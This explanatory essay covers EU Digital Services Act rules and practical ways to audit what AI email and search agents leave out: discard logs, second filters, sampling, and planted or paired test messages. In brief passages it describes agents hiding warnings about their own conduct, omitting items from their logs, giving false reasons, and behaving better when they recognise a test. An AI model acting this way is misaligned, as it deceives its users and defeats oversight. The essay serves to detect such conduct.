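The official whose agent hid an engineer's warning might have found it by looking through the messages the agent had dropped. She could also have asked a colleague to send a similar warning and checked whether it reached her. European law gives people some rights over how large online services choose what to show them, but it probably doesn't cover a private inbox. Users therefore depend mostly on the records and controls that come with their agent, and on tests they run themselves.

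### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law from 2022, uses the term "recommender system" for a program that suggests or ranks items for users, such as the one behind a social media feed.

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires online platforms to explain their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must set out in plain language the main parameters, including the most significant criteria, and any options users have to change them. Freshfields' *Algorithmic transparency under the DSA* gives watch history and location as examples of parameters and notes that platforms don't have to list every one.

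A general list of this kind reveals little about any particular omission. Google has already named three signals that AI Inbox uses to work out who matters to a user, which is roughly what Article 27 would require. But a user who reads them still can't tell whether Gmail left out an email from a new landlord's agent.

Published criteria can also help spammers. If an agent's operator announces that emails with deadlines rank higher, spammers will add deadlines. The risk depends on how easy the signal is to fake. An operator could safely disclose that emails from frequent correspondents rank higher, because a spammer can't make the user write to them every week.

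Article 38 applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system they use, they must offer at least one option, such as a chronological feed, that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's interests.

Switching off profiling would help the person whose chatbot searched for "wind farm objections" because its memory contained a letter it had helped write. It wouldn't help much with source preferences, because an agent can favour Booking.com over Agoda for everyone without profiling anybody.

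No figures appear to have been published on how many people find or use the non-profiling option. A platform that offers several ranking options must make them directly accessible where the ranked content appears, but it doesn't have to make the non-profiling one the default. Platforms have a reason not to promote it, since people in the Meta experiment spent less time on a chronological feed. Bruns (2026) records that it is still somewhat unclear whether rules like these have had good results, in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, his notes on a September keynote by the researcher Katrin Weller.

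Researchers can inspect more than users can. Article 40 of the DSA lets vetted researchers request internal data from the largest services to study "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to media pluralism. Other researchers have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024), an article on the DSA's transparency rules, argues that the effect of these rules depends on the bodies that oversee them.

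The procedure for requesting internal data began in October 2025. By May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests but had not yet obtained any data, according to a Commission official quoted by Brandstätter (2026) in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch filed one of the earliest requests, asking how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many just read the AI Overview. Only Google knows how many people saw an answer and didn't click, because website owners can count only their visitors.

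### Whether the rules reach an inbox or a digest

An email agent doesn't fit the DSA's definition of an online platform, because a platform disseminates information to the public. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* defines this as making information available to a potentially unlimited number of third parties at the request of whoever provided it. A landlord who emails a tenant isn't asking for the message to be made available that widely. The law's introductory text also excludes interpersonal communication services from the definition, as the Information Law and Policy Lab (2025) explains in a study for the Dutch competition authority.

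The closest official decision concerns WhatsApp, which the European Commission designated a very large online platform in January 2026 because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting updates to a wide audience. The Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) says that private messages remain excluded. By the same reasoning, Gmail's AI Inbox would probably fall outside Articles 27 and 38, however many people use it.

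An inbox agent isn't an online search engine under the DSA either, because that term covers services that let people search, in principle, all websites, and the agent searches only one mailbox.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, the legal scholar Mast (2026) expects other chatbots with similar search functions to follow once they have enough users. He also points out that lawmakers designed the DSA for services that distribute other people's content, so some of its rules fit chatbots imperfectly.

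Article 27 is one of the rules that don't apply to ChatGPT. It requires platforms to explain their main parameters in their terms and conditions, but Freshfields notes that this duty doesn't cover search engines, which is how the Commission classified ChatGPT. In *Between Search and Platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) had argued that ChatGPT is a hybrid of a search engine and a platform, partly because it stores what users type and the custom versions they build. If the Commission had classified it as both, OpenAI would presumably have had to publish its main parameters too.

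Article 38 applies to search engines, but it is hard to say what it requires of a chatbot. In *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues that ChatGPT's memory of past sessions should count as profiling, so letting users turn memory off and use a temporary chat might be enough. But people also reveal their jobs, health worries and politics within a single conversation, and it isn't clear whether ChatGPT's use of those details in its later answers also counts as profiling.

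A digest, such as a morning briefing that an assistant compiles from news sites and the user's Gmail, is a harder case still. The news comes from a web search, though the user typed no query, and the rest comes from private messages. OpenAI must assess risks from its search service and "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) suggest in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these systems may include the chat function, which would bring more of ChatGPT within the rules. The same argument might extend to a digest, but it would require OpenAI only to assess risks, not to show a user what the digest left out.

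| What does the choosing | Must explain its main parameters (Article 27) | Must offer an option without profiling (Article 38) | Researchers can request internal data (Article 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very large platform's feed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT's web search | No | Yes, from January 2027, if it counts as a recommender system | Yes, from January 2027 |
| An assistant's digest of news and email | Unclear | Unclear | Possibly, for the part based on web search |
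| An agent sorting private email | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

The Commission doesn't appear to have published guidance on how Article 38 applies to chatbots or digests. It may also have to decide how the DSA applies to Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. Italy's communications regulator asked the Commission to assess both search tools in April 2026 after newspaper publishers complained, according to Reuters' *Italy’s media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026).

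Even where Article 40 applies, researchers may have nothing to request if operators don't record what their agents discard. If OpenAI keeps lists of the pages ChatGPT retrieved but didn't cite, researchers could measure which sources ChatGPT leaves out in real use, not only in experiments.

### Keeping a record of what was dropped

A discard log is a record, open to the user, of what a filter dropped or demoted and why. The spam folder is an early and incomplete form of one. Iqbal and colleagues used it to count the campaign emails that Gmail had rejected, and to correct the filter by moving those emails out of the folder.

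An agent's log could include a reason for each decision. For the notice about lapsing house insurance, the entry might read, "Archived. Unknown sender, looks like marketing." A user who knows their policy is up for renewal could quickly spot the mistake without opening the email.

A stated reason may not be the real one, as with some of Mr. Gates's notes. Stated reasons can still expose mistakes, as when Gemma apparently confused the country of Georgia with the American state.

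Users can also test the reason an agent gives for discarding something. If the agent says it archived a message for lacking a deadline, the user can have someone send the same message with a deadline. If the agent archives that too, the missing deadline wasn't the whole explanation.

An agent's own log of discarded messages may be incomplete, because an agent that loses or hides a message might also leave it out of the log. A separate program can check for this by counting. If 300 messages arrived and the agent showed 40, the log should have 260 entries. If it has 259, one message is missing from the log.

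Some omissions never appear in a log of messages. When an agent summarises a bank statement but leaves out the higher overdraft fees, it hasn't discarded the message, so the log doesn't record the omission. A log also can't list a hotel on a website the agent never searched, though it can list the sites the agent did search.

Keeping a log creates a privacy risk. An entry such as "Archived: follow-up from a fertility clinic, no reply needed" condenses a sensitive email into one line that an employer, a partner or an intruder could read quickly. A log of everything a search agent considered would record the user's interests in detail. Deleting entries after 30 days limits the damage, but a user who learns of a missed rent letter after two months will find no entry for it. The log could keep only the sender, date and decision for longer, and the user could find the rest in the original message.

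### Rules and senders who always pass

A user can avoid some omissions by deciding in advance what the agent must show. They can write a rule such as "always show messages with an invoice attached". An even simpler option is to list senders whose messages are always shown, such as the user's landlord, bank, doctor and children's school.

These rules work best outside the language model. Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent lost an instruction when it shortened a long conversation. That can't happen to a rule in the mail program that moves the landlord's messages to a protected folder before the agent sees them. A prompt injection can't change the rule either, as long as the agent has no permission to edit the mail program's settings.

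A list of protected senders wouldn't have helped with the insurance notice, which came from an unfamiliar sender. The list also works only if the agent can identify senders reliably. A fraudster may copy the landlord's name, and someone who breaks into the landlord's real account will pass any address check. The agent should therefore deliver protected messages to the user without treating them as safe to act on.

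A long list of protected senders makes important messages hard to find again, for example if 80 senders together write 150 messages a day. One compromise is to protect a few senders completely and require the agent to give everyone else at least one line.

### A second filter

A user can also give the discarded items to a second filter from another supplier. This takes much less time than reading them all.

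Suppose an agent discards 1,000 messages, ten of them important. A second filter flags six of the ten, along with 50 unimportant ones. The user reads the 56 flagged messages and recovers six important ones. If the user had instead read 56 discarded messages chosen at random, the chance of finding even one important message would have been 44%.

A second filter is less useful if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first, as happens when two search agents avoid the same sites. A filter that works differently may be a better choice than another language model. For example, a simple rule could flag every discarded message that comes from a new sender and mentions the user's address. It would make many mistakes, but different ones from the first filter's.

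Two filters can also give an estimate of what both of them missed. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing animals, then catching a second sample. For a week's email, it works like this:

1. The first agent shows 40 messages that the user considers important.
2. The second agent sorts the same mail separately and shows 36 important messages. Of these, 30 are also among the first agent's 40.
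3. The second agent therefore found 30 of the first agent's 40, or 75%.
4. If it found 75% of all important messages, its 36 are three quarters of the total, so there were 48.
5. Together the two agents showed 40 + 36 − 30 = 46 different messages. About two important ones are still missing.

This works only if the agents' mistakes are independent. If both tend to overlook messages from strangers, they will agree more often, and the estimate will be too low. A user could then read that two messages are missing when ten are.

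Letting a second company read the same mail also means two companies could leak it instead of one. Running the second filter on the user's own computer would reduce this risk, if the computer is powerful enough.

### A filter the user controls

*LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that users collect their own data from several platforms and have an agent personalise what they see. Amazon has records of what a person buys and YouTube has records of what they watch, but only the user can combine the two and add the reasons behind them. EU data protection law already gives people the right to download much of this data.

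They tested the idea with 15 participants, who downloaded their data and processed it with agents built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In one task, the agent had to rank a list that mixed the items a participant bought from Amazon over the next three months with 40 others from related categories. In the other, it recommended YouTube videos. Participants watched the videos without knowing what data the agent had used, then said whether they would have wanted to watch them.

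| Measure | One platform's data | Data from several platforms |
|---|---|---|
| At least one real purchase in the top five | 86.6% | 90.0% |
| Share of real purchases in the top five | 60.1% | 63.9% |
| Videos participants wanted, based on their YouTube habits | 61.5% | 64.6% |
| Videos participants wanted, on interests they hadn't shown on YouTube | 45.3% | 58.3% |

The largest gain, 13 percentage points, was in finding interests that YouTube's data didn't reveal. A filter with data on only one part of someone's life will tend to leave out whatever belongs to the rest. Even with the extra data, more than a third of the items people bought were missing from the top five, although some omissions were unavoidable if a participant bought more than five things.

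The experiment doesn't show that a user's agent beats Amazon or YouTube. Both columns show results from the same kind of agent given different data, whereas the platforms' own systems can also learn from millions of other customers. The experiment also included only fifteen people, too few to show how well this would work for everyone.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that downloading the data is tedious and that running the agent costs money. Sending everything to one AI company could also give it a fuller picture of the user than any platform has now. They expect better tools and models that run on personal devices to solve these problems. If they are right, users will be able to choose and change the filter but will still need a way to check it.

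### How many discards to check

The simplest check is to read some of the discarded items at random. If a share p of them is important and the user checks n, the chance of finding at least one important item is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of discards that are important | Chance that 50 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 59 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | About 3,000 |

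A user who checks 50 discarded items and finds nothing important has learned little about a filter if 1% of its discards are important. With 95% confidence, the check rules out only rates above about 6%.

Even an agent that applies the rule p × L > c correctly will discard some important items, so finding one doesn't prove that the filter is bad. The user has to weigh the number of misses and the harm they caused against the time the agent saved.

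Checking discards also brings back some of the work the agent was supposed to take over. At five seconds a line, going through 260 discards a day takes almost 22 minutes. Checking ten a day takes less than a minute, but reaching 299 checks then takes 30 days. By then the operator may have updated the model, and the early checks would apply only to the older version.

Users can find more mistakes with the same effort by checking where mistakes are most likely. Suppose 1% of all discarded messages are important, but 8% of those from unfamiliar senders are. A user who checks only messages from unfamiliar senders needs 36 checks for a 95% chance of finding an important one, compared with 299 when checking all discards at random. Some checks should still be random, because this method misses mistakes among messages from familiar senders.

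People can also share the work of checking discards. If 1,000 employees use the same agent and each checks three discards, the company gets 3,000 checks, and each person spends about 15 seconds. The employees need to report only whether a message was important, not what it contained. For consumers, the operator could collect the answers and publish the miss rate.

### Why random checks miss targeted omission

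Random checks work well on a sloppy filter, which makes many mistakes, but badly on an agent that hides only a few particular messages. Suppose the official's agent discards 10,000 messages a year, and the engineer's warning is the only one it should have kept. If the official checks 299 of the discards at random, she has a 3% chance of finding the warning. Checking 3,000 would raise her chance to only 30%.

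A user can plant test messages to check whether an agent hides warnings about its own conduct. She asks a colleague to send her a realistic complaint that the agent has been falsifying records, and the colleague later asks her in person whether she saw it. If the agent hides 90% of such warnings, one planted message has a 90% chance of exposing the problem, and two have a 99% chance if the agent treats them independently.

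A missing test message still doesn't reveal why the agent hid it. It may simply have ranked the colleague's emails as unimportant. A paired test helps to separate these explanations. The colleague sends two messages of the same length and urgency, one about the AI agent and one about, say, the payroll software. Suppose the agent hides 90% of complaints about itself and 5% of other complaints. The chance that it hides the first message and shows the second is

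0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 86%

If the agent treated both kinds alike and hid 5% of each, the chance of the same result would be about 5%. So one pair is good evidence, though repeating the test with different wording would help rule out an accident.

### AI agents as auditors

AI agents can run paired tests on a much larger scale. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 X accounts controlled by GPT-4o from 5 to 28 November 2024, just after the American election. They had no access to X's code, so they could learn about its ranking only from the posts it showed.

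The audit worked as follows:

1. The researchers wrote 14 personas, each with an age, gender, location, education and political outlook, based on census and survey data.
2. They gave each persona 80 accounts. GPT-4o received the same description for all 80 and decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.
3. Twenty of the accounts had a profile that matched the persona. In each of three other groups of 20, the researchers changed one thing X could see or infer: age, gender or location.
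4. Every account used both the ranked feed and the chronological one, in four short sessions a day each.

The accounts for each persona followed the same instructions, so a consistent difference between the groups would come from X's response to the profile rather than from the user's behaviour. These two causes are hard to separate with human volunteers, because a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old usually also like different posts.

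Across all accounts, the ranked feed contained 39% more toxic posts than the chronological one, from a low baseline of about 4%. The increase was 80% for left-leaning personas, with no clear change for right-leaning personas. Ranking also reduced left-leaning posts by 17% for right-leaning personas, but had no clear effect for left-leaning personas.

In the paired tests, changing a persona's age, gender or location made almost no reliable difference on average. Only two of 18 estimates were statistically significant, and neither remained so after Morosini and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. But when they analysed each persona separately, 26 of 252 estimates were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, and joint tests across the personas also found real differences. The same profile change could increase one kind of post for one persona and reduce it for another.

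An auditor who checks only an email agent's average behavior could miss targeted omission. Suppose the agent hides 10% more warnings about fees from customers who rarely complain and 10% fewer from those who often do. If the two groups are equal in size, the differences cancel out in the average. To find the problem, the auditor has to think of comparing these groups and needs enough accounts in each.

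Morosini and colleagues call their results for individual personas exploratory, because each group had only 20 accounts. All the accounts were new, and GPT-4o may not behave like a real user. The researchers also had to imitate human browsing speeds and use internet addresses that matched each account's location to reduce the risk that X would suspend the accounts.

An email agent should be easier to audit than X's feed in one respect, because the tester can write every message. On X, two accounts might see different posts because they logged in at different times. A tester could fill 100 mailboxes with the same 500 emails, change one sender or one sentence in half of the mailboxes, and count the emails the agent shows in each half. These mailboxes would lack the years of correspondence that an agent in real use draws on, so an operator or regulator might have to repeat the test on copies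 of real mailboxes, with the owners' consent.

An agent that recognises a test, as Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes seemed to in Lynch's study, could behave better during it. A mailbox full of invented colleagues is probably easier to recognise as a test than one odd email in a real inbox. It would therefore help if the official asked someone who already writes to her to send the planted complaint on an ordinary working day, in their usual style.
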